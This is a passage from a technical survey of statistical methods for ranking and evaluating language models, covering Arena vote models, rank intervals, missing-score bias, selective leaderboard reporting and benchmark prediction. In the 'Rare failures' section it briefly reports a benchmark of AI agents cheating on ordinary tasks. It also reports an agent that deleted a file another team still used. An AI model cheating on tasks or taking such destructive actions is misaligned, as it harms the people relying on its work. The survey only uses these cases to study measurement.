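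These intervals hold for one model or one pair at a time, so a claim about a whole ranking needs wider ones. Thirty models form 435 pairs, and if all thirty were equally good, separate 95% intervals would still show a difference in about 22 pairs.

### Rankings from pairwise votes

Some rankings rest on votes instead of scores. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user submits a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The usual model for such votes gives each AI model an ability in each category of prompt, such as mathematics or creative writing:

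chance that model a beats model b in category c = σ(T_ac − T_bc)

This is the Rasch model with an opponent in place of the item. Only differences within a column matter, so analysts make each column sum to zero.

Arena's categories differ greatly in size, and a separate fit for each one is unstable where votes are scarce. Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, assume instead that the matrix T has low rank, so that votes on coding can also improve the estimates for mathematics. (A tensor extends a matrix to further dimensions, such as the user's language, but their Arena experiment has only models and categories.)

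They used 81,150 votes on 30 models in ten categories. The largest category had about seven times as many votes as the smallest. Three factors accounted for about 95% of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. A rank-3 matrix of this shape has 108 free parameters when each column must sum to zero, compared with 290 for ten separate fits.

Their estimator corrects the low-rank fit much as CollabEval corrects its predictions. It fits the matrix to some of the votes, computes the prediction errors on the rest and adds a weighted average of those errors to the estimate. The weights depend on the quantity being estimated. For the gap between two models in mathematics, mathematics votes on those two models get the most weight, but other votes contribute through the shared factors. If the low-rank model is right, no comparable estimator has a smaller variance in large samples.

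To test it, they drew random subsets of the votes 500 times and compared the results with separate fits to all the votes. The spread in this table is the standard deviation of the estimates from draw to draw, averaged over four quantities such as Gemini 2.5 Pro's ability in mathematics:

| Share of votes | Votes | Spread, separate fits | Spread, low-rank | 95% intervals containing the reference, separate | Same, low-rank |
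|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16,230 | 0.160 | 0.129 | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| 10% | 8,115 | 0.298 | 0.203 | 95.6% | 95.2% |
| 5% | 4,058 | 0.379 | 0.252 | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| 2% | 1,623 | 2.245 | 0.408 | 94.7% | 91.5% |

The low-rank method's advantage grew as votes became scarcer. At 2% of the votes, mathematics had only about 130 for 30 models, or about nine appearances per model. Some models probably won or lost every vote, which makes their separately estimated abilities diverge to plus or minus infinity.

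The low-rank intervals became less reliable at the same time, and contained the reference value only 91.5% of the time at 2%. This shortfall is more likely to come from applying large-sample formulas to too few votes than from the rank-3 assumption. An error from that assumption would be about the same size in every row of the table, so it would matter least where the intervals are widest.

How much the low-rank method helps to order two models correctly depends on the gap between them. Gemini 2.5 Pro led OpenAI's o3 by 0.273 on technical coding, which corresponds to winning about 57% of votes between them. With 20% of the votes, the spread of the estimated gap was 0.140 for the separate fits and 0.116 for the low-rank method. If the estimates follow a bell curve centered on the reference gap, the separate fits would put the two models in the wrong order about 2.6% of the time, compared with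 0.9% for the low-rank method.

Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun also tried a variant that gives every type of match equal influence. Its theory requires weaker conditions, but its estimates of all four quantities varied more than those of the separate fits. For Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics ability, the spread was 0.355, compared with 0.199 for the separate fits and 0.151 for the main method.

### Intervals for ranks

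A model's rank depends on whether it is ahead of or behind each of its competitors. With 30 models that means 29 gaps, and one mistaken sign is enough to make the rank wrong. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) turns the estimated gaps into an interval for the rank:

1. Estimate the gap to each competitor, with its standard error.
2. Simulate the errors in all 29 gaps together, by multiplying each vote's contribution by a random number. The same random number applies to a vote wherever it appears, which preserves the correlations between gaps.
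3. Record the largest error in each simulation, measured in standard errors, and find the value that 95% of the simulations stay below.
4. Extend each gap's interval by that many standard errors in both directions.
5. Count the competitors that are clearly better (A) and clearly worse (B). The rank lies between 1 + A and 30 − B.

An interval for a single gap extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. Dividing the permitted error equally among the 29 gaps would widen that to 3.13. The simulated value can be smaller than 3.13 because all the gaps involve the same model, so their errors are correlated.

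Suppose 2 competitors are clearly better than a model, 22 are clearly worse, and the other 5 comparisons are unresolved. The model's rank is then between 3 and 8, so the evaluator can conclude that it is in the top ten but not whether it is in the top five.

The method was tested on the same Arena votes, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the top three in all ten categories. The intervals in this table cover all ten categories at once. "Resolved" is the share of cases in which the interval settled whether the model was in the top ten:

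| Share of votes | Resolved, low-rank | Resolved, separate fits | Average width in places, low-rank | Same, separate fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 4% | 17.4 | 23.2 |
| 30% | 43% | 12% | 12.7 | 19.6 |
| 50% | 74% | 27% | 7.9 | 15.1 |
| 100% | 87% | 61% | 6.7 | 9.1 |

Even with all 81,150 votes, the rank interval for one of the strongest models was nearly seven places wide. A leaderboard that gives each model a single rank per category implies far more precision than the votes support.

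Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun also measured how closely each method reproduced the reference top five, using a distance that is zero when the two sets match. The low-rank method was closer with 2% of the votes, averaging 0.577 against 0.654 for separate fits, and with 20%, averaging 0.294 against 0.333. With 50%, separate fits were closer, averaging 0.198 against 0.221.

The design of the test explains at least part of that reversal. The reference ranking comes from separate fits to all the votes, so a separate fit must approach it as the subset grows, while a rank-3 fit will still differ from it wherever three factors can't describe the data. The reference also contains noise, so the result doesn't show that separate fits are closer to the models' true abilities at 50%. The low-rank method still resolved far more top-ten cases at 50%, because its intervals were narrower.

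### Rare failures

Safety tests often look for behavior that a good model shows in fewer than one run in a hundred. If a model fails in 0.8% of runs, the chance that 100 independent runs show no failure at all is

0.992¹⁰⁰ = 0.45

An evaluator would need 373 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

When every run succeeds, the usual error bars have zero width, because the estimated failure rate p is 0 and so is p(1 − p). CollabEval's interval also has zero width, because its variance and its λ both come from the measured scores, which are all the same. A better method is to rule out failure rates that would make a clean record unlikely. If the true rate were 3%, 100 runs would all succeed only about 5% of the time, so a clean record of 100 rules out rates above roughly 3%. For n runs without a failure, the upper limit is about 3/n.

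Real differences between models can be smaller than that. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests published in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which an agent told to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

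Suppose these are the true rates and an evaluator gives each model 100 independent runs. GPT-6.2 Astra would show fewer failures than Gemini 4 Neon more than 99% of the time. It would show fewer failures than GPT-6.2 Sol only about 42% of the time. The two would tie 31% of the time and come out in the wrong order 26% of the time. The evaluator would need about 5,700 runs of each to put those two in the right order 95% of the time. A small sample can therefore separate models that cheat often from models that rarely do, but it can't rank the models that rarely cheat.

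Failures may also cluster in a few scenarios. Gray Swan averages the cheating rate over 25 scenarios, and according to Faisal, each variant of a scenario runs five times. An average of 0.8% could mean a model cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario, or in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, an evaluator who saves money by testing ten random scenarios has a 60% chance of leaving out the one where the model cheats, and no number of repeats in the other scenarios would reveal the problem. For rare failures, it is safer to keep all the scenarios and run each one fewer times.

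Other models' results could show which scenarios agents are more likely to cheat in, but using this information in a control variate would help little. Even if the evaluator knew the exact cheating rate in each scenario, those rates would have a correlation of only 0.44 with the outcomes of single runs in the clustered case, because the model doesn't cheat in 80% of its runs in the bad scenario. By the variance formula, that would narrow the interval by about 10%. The information is more useful for deciding how to allocate runs. An evaluator could do more runs of the scenarios where cheating is likely, then weight the results so that each scenario still counts equally.

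## Scores that are missing for a reason

An evaluator who draws items at random can calculate how far off the results are likely to be. But in public score tables, developers and benchmark organizers decide which models have scores on which benchmarks. If those decisions are related to the scores, the estimates can be wrong by an amount that the error bars don't reflect, and collecting more scores in the same way won't correct the error.

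### Random, explained and score-dependent gaps

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, use a classification that the statistician Donald Rubin introduced in 1976:

| Standard name | What the gaps depend on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing related to the scores | An evaluator picks items by lottery |
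| Missing at random | Only scores and facts that the analyst can see | An adaptive test picks each item based on earlier answers |
| Missing not at random | The unseen score, even after allowing for everything visible | A developer leaves out a benchmark on which its model did badly |

The standard names are easy to confuse, so the terms here are random gaps, explained gaps and score-dependent gaps.

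Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, treated some missing scores as random. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, 181 of 4,576 models lacked complete results. Kearns found no link between missing results and a model's size, date or overall performance, and dropped the 181 models.

*SlopBench* (2026), a test of repetitive AI writing, has gaps that are clearly not random. Only 1.15% of the outputs are missing, but nearly all of those belong to two of the 18 models. GPT-5.6 Luna lacks 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs, including all of those for six of the 27 chat scenarios. If those six were hard, averaging over the rest would make the model look better than it is. Rescoring every model on only the scenarios that all 18 had completed did not change the top or bottom of the ranking. Seven models in the middle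 moved, each within its published rank interval.

A plain average is safe only with random gaps, and so is CollabEval's correction. Item response models also tolerate explained gaps, because the likelihood then splits into two factors:

probability of the observed scores × probability of this pattern of gaps, given the observed scores

The abilities and difficulties appear only in the first factor, so the analyst can ignore the second. This works only if the item response model is correct and the analyst keeps all the observed data that explain why scores are missing.

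The theorems on matrix completion assume random gaps. But fitting factors to the measured cells by least squares is equivalent to maximum likelihood estimation with normally distributed noise, so it can also handle explained gaps if the factor model is right. The BenchPress recipe handles them less well because it uses a plain average for each model's offset. None of these methods can correct for score-dependent gaps without further assumptions.

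### When a lower score means a better model

Suppose model A gets 70% on a set of hard items, all with difficulty +1, and model B gets 85% on a set of easy items, all with difficulty −1. In the Rasch model, each one's ability is the difficulty plus the logit of the score:

A: 1 + ln(0.70/0.30) = 1.85

B: −1 + ln(0.85/0.15) = 0.73

These abilities predict how each model would do on the items it hasn't taken:

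| Model | Hard items | Easy items | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% (measured) | 95% (predicted) | 82% |
| B | 43% (predicted) | 85% (measured) | 64% |

B was 15 points ahead on the raw scores, but A is 18 points ahead on the even mix.

The reversal depends on the two sets being 2 units apart in difficulty. A's lead in ability is that gap minus 0.89, so B would be ahead if the hard items were only half a unit harder than the easy ones. The scores of A and B alone can't determine the gap, so the evaluator has to know the difficulties from earlier tests or estimate them from models tested on items from both sets, which is the connectivity requirement described under matrix completion.

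Suppose model C took both sets and got 73% of the easy items and 27% of the hard ones. The logits are 1 and −1, so the distance is 2. If each set has 100 items and C is the only link, A's lead of 1.11 has a standard error of 0.48, and C's scores contribute nearly half of the variance. A's lead will also be overstated if C is unusually weak in the subject of the hard items, because that makes the estimated distance too large.

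### Kang's simulations

Kang simulated this problem in four settings, running each one 20 times. The table shows the average Spearman correlation with the true ranking:

| Simulated setting | Coverage | Difficulty gap | Plain averages | Two-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language tests | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Drug trials | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| Self-driving cars | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
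| Security products | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

The difficulty gap is the distance between the easiest and hardest items. The lowest correlation, mentioned earlier, came from ranking eight imaginary security products, not language models, on six types of attack. Averaging ranked the second-best product fifth and the third-best first. The correlation was the same in all 20 runs, so the ranking errors came from bias rather than noise.

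Kang then varied the coverage from 100% down to 30% and the difficulty gap from 0.5 to 5, in 150 combinations. When the missing scores were related to difficulty, the correlation for plain averages fell as low as 0.24. When scores were missing at random, it never fell below 0.77. The correlation for the two-parameter model stayed above 0.99 throughout.

These results show that averaging can fail badly, but the test favored the two-parameter model. Kang generated the data from a two-parameter model and then fitted the same kind of model, so its assumptions held exactly. He also included the most misleading cases, the weak product that faced only easy attacks and the strong one that faced mostly hard ones. Each measured cell in that setting had 500 trials, which left little noise, and every attack type had results from at least three products. Real models have uneven strengths, and benchmarks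 often give them only one attempt per item.

Kang also fixed the pattern of gaps before generating any results, so no result was missing because it was bad. The simulations therefore don't test how well the item response model handles selective reporting.

### Selective reporting

Suppose two models would each get 60 of 100 equally hard items right, but one developer leaves out 20 of its model's failures. That model now has 60 right out of 80, or 75%. The Rasch model doesn't correct for this, because other models' results show that the omitted items were no harder than the rest. The omission raises that developer's model's estimated ability by 0.69 logits.

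Score-dependent gaps do less harm to a ranking when they affect all models in the same way. Qu and colleagues simulated 1,000 models and 1,000 items, and hid every model's wrong answers on a random share of the items. Their method still recovered the order of abilities well. An item with only right answers visible gives almost no information about which model is better, so the order comes from the unaffected items.

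A developer can also hide whole rows of the matrix by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, which let some developers test versions privately without publishing every score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. As the paper discloses, several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

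To see how much luck alone could change a score, they submitted two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so this difference is unremarkable, but a developer could have published the higher score and gained those places. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

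The expected advantage grows with the number of versions. With 27 equally good versions, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average, or a little over 20 points at the precision of that experiment. In practice, versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead reflects a real difference. The paper's simulation let quality vary, but the paper reports conflicting gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 from 20 in another.

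This evidence of unpublished versions shows that developers used private testing heavily and could select results, but it doesn't measure how often they omit a weak benchmark score from an announcement.

### Why the scores alone can't reveal it

Suppose 100 models have scores on one benchmark, but only 60 have scores on a second, with an average of 70%. Perhaps nobody ran the other 40 on the second benchmark, and they would have averaged 70% too. Or perhaps their developers ran them, got an average of 40% and didn't publish the scores. The published table is the same in both cases, but the average for all 100 models is 70% in the first and 58% in the second.

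Molenberghs and colleagues proved that for any model in which the gaps depend on unseen scores, there is another in which they don't that fits the observed data equally well. The two models differ only in what they predict for the missing scores. Hiding some published scores and predicting them, the usual test of a completion method, can't show which model is right either, because it checks only scores that someone chose to publish.

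Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, tried to estimate the effect anyway, using tables of results from machine-learning papers. The economist James Heckman developed the method in the 1970s. It fits one equation for whether a paper reports a score and another for the score itself, then estimates the correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained. A positive correlation means that reported scores tend to be better than expected from the model's general ability.

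In 8 of 13 fits, the estimated correlation went to its limit of 1 or −1, which suggests that the data couldn't determine it. Some of the other estimates had opposite signs, with 0.87 for a pair of image benchmarks and −0.90 for machine translation.

The method needs an instrument, meaning something that affects whether a score is reported but not the score itself. In Howe's simulations with strong selection, where data were scarcest, 90% intervals contained the true value 89% of the time with an instrument and 40% without one. He suggests page limits and benchmark release dates as possible instruments. Release dates look doubtful for language models, because a model trained after a benchmark came out may have seen its questions.

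When a developer may have tested versions it didn't publish, analysts can still calculate how much selection a result could withstand. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) does this for a model's lead over a fixed rival. At the usual 5% level, a lead of 1.64 standard errors is enough if the developer tested one version. If it tested 27 and nothing is known about how similar they were, the lead must be about 2.90 standard errors. The required lead is smaller for similar versions, because choosing the best of several near-copies adds less luck to the score. Yang and Chen therefore plot the number of hidden versions that a lead can withstand against the lowest correlation between the versions' scores, but they don't try to estimate how many versions there were.

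Even the correlation is hard to guess from public models. In one family of five related models, it was 0.89 across all items but 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores, which determined the ranking. The smaller benchmark accounted for 91% of the random error in that average because it had only 9% of the items.

The test covered 394 pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically significant, even assuming no hidden versions. Private selection can change the verdict only when the lead is otherwise significant, as it was in the other three pairs.

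A more direct check is to run some of the missing evaluations. Suppose an evaluator runs 25 of them, chosen at random, and the scores average 6 points below the predictions. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average has a standard error of 2, so the predictions for the missing scores are almost certainly too high on average. This check works only for models the evaluator can still run. For hidden versions, Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every submitted score permanently and limit how many versions a developer can test at once, for example to three.

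### Ranking with a Borda count

Some evaluators need only a ranking, and their tasks may use units that don't mix, such as accuracy and speed. A Borda count gives each system one point for every system it beats on a task and adds up the points. Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation*, extended it to tables with missing scores:

1. For each task, rank the systems that have scores.
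2. List every complete ranking that keeps those systems in the same order, with the missing systems inserted in all possible positions.
3. Give each system its average number of points over these rankings.
4. Add up the points from all tasks.

Suppose X beats Y on a task and Z has no score. Z could come first, second or third. Averaged over these three possible rankings, X gets 1.67 points, Z gets 1 and Y gets 0.33. A formula gives these averages without listing the rankings, whose number grows very quickly as systems are added.

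The Borda count gives a missing system the points for a middle place, however good the system is. If Z would have come last, its developer gains a point by withholding the score. If Z is the best system on every other task, it loses a point because the score is missing. An item response model or matrix completion would give a better estimate by using Z's other results. The Borda count also ignores margins, so a win by 30 points counts the same as a win by 0.1.

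Himmi and colleagues tested the method by deleting scores and comparing the resulting ranking with the one from the full table. When 5% to 40% of the scores were missing, Kendall's tau was more than 0.10 higher than for a plain average of the remaining scores. But they deleted the scores at random, so the test doesn't show how the method handles selective reporting. The choice of method also matters, since the Borda count and the plain average agreed on the best system in only 10% to 52% of cases across four benchmark collections.

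### Comparing answers to similar questions

All these methods discard the text of the models' answers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of the same name that stores this text for many evaluations. Helm and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks and 165 models in it. The typical model had results on only five benchmarks, which helps explain why most pairs of models had none in common. On most benchmarks, all the models had answered the same questions, but on seven built around games or head-to-head contests, they had often answered different ones.

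Two models can be compared even if they never answered the same question, provided that some of their questions were similar. Helm and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Use an embedding model to turn each question and each answer into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. For two models, compare every answer from one with every answer from the other, giving more weight to pairs of answers whose questions are alike.
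3. Convert the weighted similarities into distances, and place the models on a map with eight dimensions.
4. Predict a model's score on a benchmark from the scores of the five nearest models that have run it.

The similarity in step 2 is

sum of (question similarity × answer similarity) / sum of question similarities

Suppose one pair of answers has a question similarity of 0.9 and an answer similarity of 0.8, and another pair has 0.1 and 0.2. The result is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2)/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.74, and the pair with similar questions contributes 0.72 of that.

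They tested this on 93 models and 18 tasks from HELM, and on 45 models and 16 tasks from Every Eval Ever. When predicting a model's score, they left out all other models from the same developer. The first table gives the average error in points when each model had answered one or eight questions per task:

| Method | HELM, 1 question | HELM, 8 questions | Every Eval Ever, 1 question | Every Eval Ever, 8 questions |
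|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 29.2 | 9.2 | 22.4 | 8.1 |
| Rasch model | 34.8 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 13.9 |
| Answers to identical questions | 17.1 | 11.1 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| Answers to similar questions | 13.7 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Similar questions and plain average combined | 12.6 | 7.3 | 6.8 | 5.0 |

Using similar questions as well as identical ones helped most when each model had answered only one question, because two models had then rarely answered the same one. With eight questions on HELM, combining the map with the plain average gave a lower error than either alone.

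The Rasch model did worse than the plain average on HELM, and going from one question per task to eight barely helped it. Helm and colleagues attribute this to the lack of shared questions, since each model drew its own from a pool of up to 120 per task. In the largest pools, a question had on average fewer than one answer when each model took one question, and about six when each took eight. They also estimated difficulties only from the largest block of models and questions with no gaps, which leaves out most of the data when answers are this scattered. A Rasch model can use every measured cell, so the result shows the problems with scattered questions and this way of fitting, but it isn't a fair measure of what item response models can do. The Rasch figures for HELM also leave out the translation tasks, which aren't scored as right or wrong.

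The second table covers tasks on which the model had answered nothing. Models had results on half of the tasks, or on a fifth of them in the sparse test, which used ten models:

| Method | HELM, 10 models | HELM, 93 models | HELM, sparse | Every Eval Ever, 10 models | Every Eval Ever, 45 models | Every Eval Ever, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix completion (BenchPress method) | 13.9 | 10.5 | 20.8 | 10.9 | 9.6 | 14.4 |
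| Answers to similar questions | 12.0 | 10.4 | 17.1 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Both combined | 12.0 | 10.0 | 17.2 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 10.8 |

Matrix completion needs many models to estimate its factors, so adding the answers helped most when there were only ten models. With all 93 HELM models, the combined method's half-point advantage was not statistically significant. On Every Eval Ever, the combined method was clearly better even with all 45 models. Embedding the questions and answers for that test took about 13 minutes and cost less than $2, but it is only possible if the answers were saved.

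Helm and colleagues measured these errors on scores hidden at random, although the store's real gaps motivated the work. They needed the true scores to check the predictions, so they started from blocks of models and tasks with complete results and hid cells within them. They note that the real gaps are related to the developer, the release date and how well a model was expected to do. Comparing answers doesn't remove the bias from selective reporting. If developers publish a benchmark score only when it is good, a model's nearest neighbors with scores on that benchmark will be the ones that did well, and the prediction will be too high.

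## Models stronger than those in the historical data

Estimates can be biased even without selective reporting. An evaluator with complete results for every historical model may still underestimate a new one, because the new model can do things that none of the earlier ones could.

### Items that no earlier model solved

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, and no historical model has solved 20 of them. A new model, X, solves 10 of those 20 and 70 of the other 80, so its true score is 80%. A method that fills the cells of the 20 never-solved items with zeros underestimates X by 10 points, even if it gets the other 80 items exactly right:

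| Model | Other 80 items | Never-solved 20 items | True score | Score with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model X | 70 | 10 | 80% | 70% |
| New model Y | 74 | 2 | 76% | 74% |
| Best historical model | 75 | 0 | 75% | 75% |

The estimated order is the reverse of the true one. If X and Y had solved the same number of the 20 items, the zeros would have lowered both scores equally and left their order unchanged. Both could still have ranked too low against the historical models, whose full scores are known.

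A random sample includes never-solved items in proportion to their share of the benchmark. Of 50 random items, about 10 come from this group, and X solves about 5 of those 10. The sample average has a standard error of 4 points but is unbiased.

Other methods also handle these items badly. In an item response model, the predicted chance of solving them depends heavily on the prior. Clustering items by right and wrong answers puts all 20 in one group, because their records are identical. A single anchor item then represents a fifth of the benchmark, so X gets credit for all 20 items or for none.

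Scores can quickly rise above the historical range. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Ten agents that each completed 2.5% of the projects would together have completed at most 25%. An evaluator who assumed that Claude Fable 5.2 would fail every project that none of the ten had completed would have estimated its score at 25% or less.

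### Eleven methods on nineteen benchmarks

*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measured how much this matters in practice. It used 19 benchmarks, each with 277 to 50,000 items and complete results for 83 to 448 models. Eighteen of the benchmarks test language models, and the other, ImageNet, tests image recognition.

They divided the models in two ways. For the test on similar models, a random 75% served as historical models and the other 25% as new ones. For the test on stronger models, the historical models were the lowest-scoring 50% and the new ones the top 30%. Each method could use 50, 100 or 200 items per new model, and they repeated every experiment 100 times. The table gives the average error in points over the 19 benchmarks:

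| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random items | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random items plus regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random draws, plus regression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Regression that selects its own items (lasso) | 3.6 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
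| Items and weights optimized together | 3.0 | 1.9 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| Low-rank matrix completion | 3.7 | 2.1 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 11.2 |
| tinyBenchmarks, item response prediction | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| tinyBenchmarks, mixed estimate | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Weighting estimator | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

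On models similar to those in the historical data, a very simple method did better than almost every other method. It draws random items, then fits a penalized (ridge) regression that predicts a model's full score from its answers to those items. With 50 items, this reduced the error by an average of 37% compared with the plain average of the same items. Choosing the best of 10,000 random draws raised the reduction only to 42%. The mixed estimate from tinyBenchmarks reduced the error by 30% and took 29 minutes to fit on ImageNet, while the ridge regression took 0.02 seconds.

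On stronger models, the same regression had about three times the error of the plain average. Lasso and matrix completion had even larger errors. The item response methods had errors only slightly above the plain average's at 50 items. One likely reason is that they can assign a new model a higher ability than any historical model's, which raises its predicted chance of answering each hard item correctly.

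Zhang and colleagues conclude that these methods fail on new frontier models, where evaluators need them most. Their test is severe, though, because it leaves out the models between the two groups. A developer's records usually include the best models released so far, as did the training data in BenchPress's test on later releases. The experiment also measured errors in scores, not in rankings.

### Why the regression underestimates strong models

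Part of the cause is a correction that is sensible for ordinary models. Consider a simplified regression that uses only the sample average. If the historical models average 40% and a similar new model gets 50% on its sample, some of that lead is probably luck, so the best prediction is below 50%. The regression multiplies the lead by

variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + sampling variance)

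Suppose the historical models' true scores have a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 8 points, and a sample of 50 items has a standard error of 7 points. The multiplier applied to a new model's distance from the mean is then 64/(64 + 49), or 0.57. A new model with a true score of 80% gets a prediction of about 40 + 0.57 × 40, or 63%, which is 17 points too low. Two new models at 80% and 85% would stay in the right order on average, but the predicted gap between them would shrink from 5 points to less than 3.

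More items should reduce this problem. With 200 items, the multiplier would be 0.84 and the model's estimated score would be only about 6 points too low. Yet the measured error of the full regression fell only from 13.6 to 11.1 points, so luck can't be the whole explanation. Items that no historical model solved may also contribute. The regression sets each item's weight based on how the historical models' answers to it vary. If every answer is wrong, the weight is zero, and a new model gets no credit for solving the item even when the item is in the sample.

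Bowyer and colleagues saw a milder form of the same pattern in their own method, which tended to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest. The method favors items of medium difficulty for the historical models, and a much stronger model may pass all the items it selects. Several such models would then get the same estimate, so they also couldn't be ranked against each other. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the selected subsets on models far better or far worse than the historical ones.

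### The weighting estimator

The only method that beat the plain average on stronger models was one that Zhang and colleagues adapted from the statistics of missing data, augmented inverse propensity weighting. The general version gives each measured item a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. In a simple random sample all the chances are equal, so the weighted average is the plain average. The "augmented" part adds predictions:

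1. Run the new model on n random items out of N.
2. Fit a ridge regression that predicts the new model's answer to an item from the historical models' answers to the same item.
3. Use it to predict the new model's result on every item.
4. Compute the estimated score:

measured average + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on unmeasured items − average prediction on measured items)

This is the control-variate formula with λ = 1. Unlike CollabEval, it doesn't use cross-fitting, so the same answers train the regression and correct it. The bias this causes disappears as the sample grows.

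The simple regression treats each historical model as one data point, so its fit describes how weak models' answers relate to weak models' scores. The weighting estimator uses the same answers but treats each measured item as one data point, so its fit describes the new model itself. If X solves about half of the never-solved items in its sample, the estimator's regression can learn to give X a substantial chance on the other never-solved items too.

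With 50 items, the weighting estimator beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks when the new models were stronger than the historical ones. It reduced error by 12.6% on average, about the same as running 65 random items instead of 50. On similar models, the average reduction was 30.4%, equivalent to doubling the sample. The gains shrank with larger samples, falling to 2.3% on stronger models and 12.4% on similar ones at 200 items.

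Zhang and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the growing share of the benchmark already run. That can't be the full reason, because they were estimating the score on a finite benchmark, and for such a score the relative gain doesn't depend on the share of items run.

They also state that random sampling with twice as many items beats every method, even on similar models. Their averages don't support this at the smallest size, where the simple regression had an error of 2.9 points with 50 items and random sampling had an error of 3.3 with 100. The statement holds for stronger models, where the weighting estimator had an error of 4.0 points with 50 items and random sampling had an error of 3.1 with 100.

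### Strength and similarity

A new model can also be unusual without being stronger. To study this, Zhang and colleagues measured how often two models succeed or fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For models with accuracies of 80% and 60%, the expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 56%. If they actually agree on 78% of items, their similarity is (0.78 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56), or 0.5. A new model's similarity to the historical models is the average of its similarities to each of them.

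Apart from plain random sampling, almost every method had larger errors for models less similar to those in the historical data. This was also true of the weighting estimator, because its gains depend on how accurate its predictions are. On ImageNet, it had a lower average error with 50 images than random sampling had with 100, but random sampling was more accurate for the least similar models.

Bowyer and colleagues confirmed that this kind of correction works best when the new models are stronger than the historical ones. When the new models were similar to the historical ones, it did worse than their own regression. When they left whole families of models out of the historical data, the gap between the best methods narrowed, but their regression generally stayed ahead. Their regression was therefore affected less by unfamiliar families than by stronger models.

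### Adapting the items to the new model

Since similarity matters so much, an evaluator could look for the historical models that most resemble the new one. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, had already proposed a method for this, called TailoredBench, a few months before Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's comparison:

1. Choose ten anchor items by clustering, and run the new model on them.
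2. Find the historical models with the most similar results on those ten items. The method kept between 33 and 45 of them, depending on the benchmark.
3. Cluster the items again using only these models' results. Keep the ten original anchors and add 10 to 30 new ones.
4. Run the new anchors, then estimate the result on every other item from its anchor.

The estimate in step 4 is

(result on anchor + 0.5) × (a′ + 0.5)/(a + 0.5) − 0.5

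where a and a′ are the selected models' average results on the anchor and on the other item. If the new model solves an anchor that 80% of the selected models solved, its estimated result on an item that 60% of them solved is 1.5 × 1.1/1.3 − 0.5, or 0.77.

The tests covered five benchmarks with 99 to 153 models each. With 20 to 40 items, TailoredBench's errors were on average 31.4% lower than those of the best competing method. On HellaSwag with 30 items, its error was 1.8 points compared with 4.3, and its Kendall's tau was 0.913 compared with 0.877. With 150 items, TailoredBench and tinyBenchmarks had the same error on HellaSwag.

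Yuan and colleagues split the models at random, so these results are for similar models. They also ran a harder test on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, with 30 items. All the new models came from the Llama family, and the historical models either included other Llama models or didn't:

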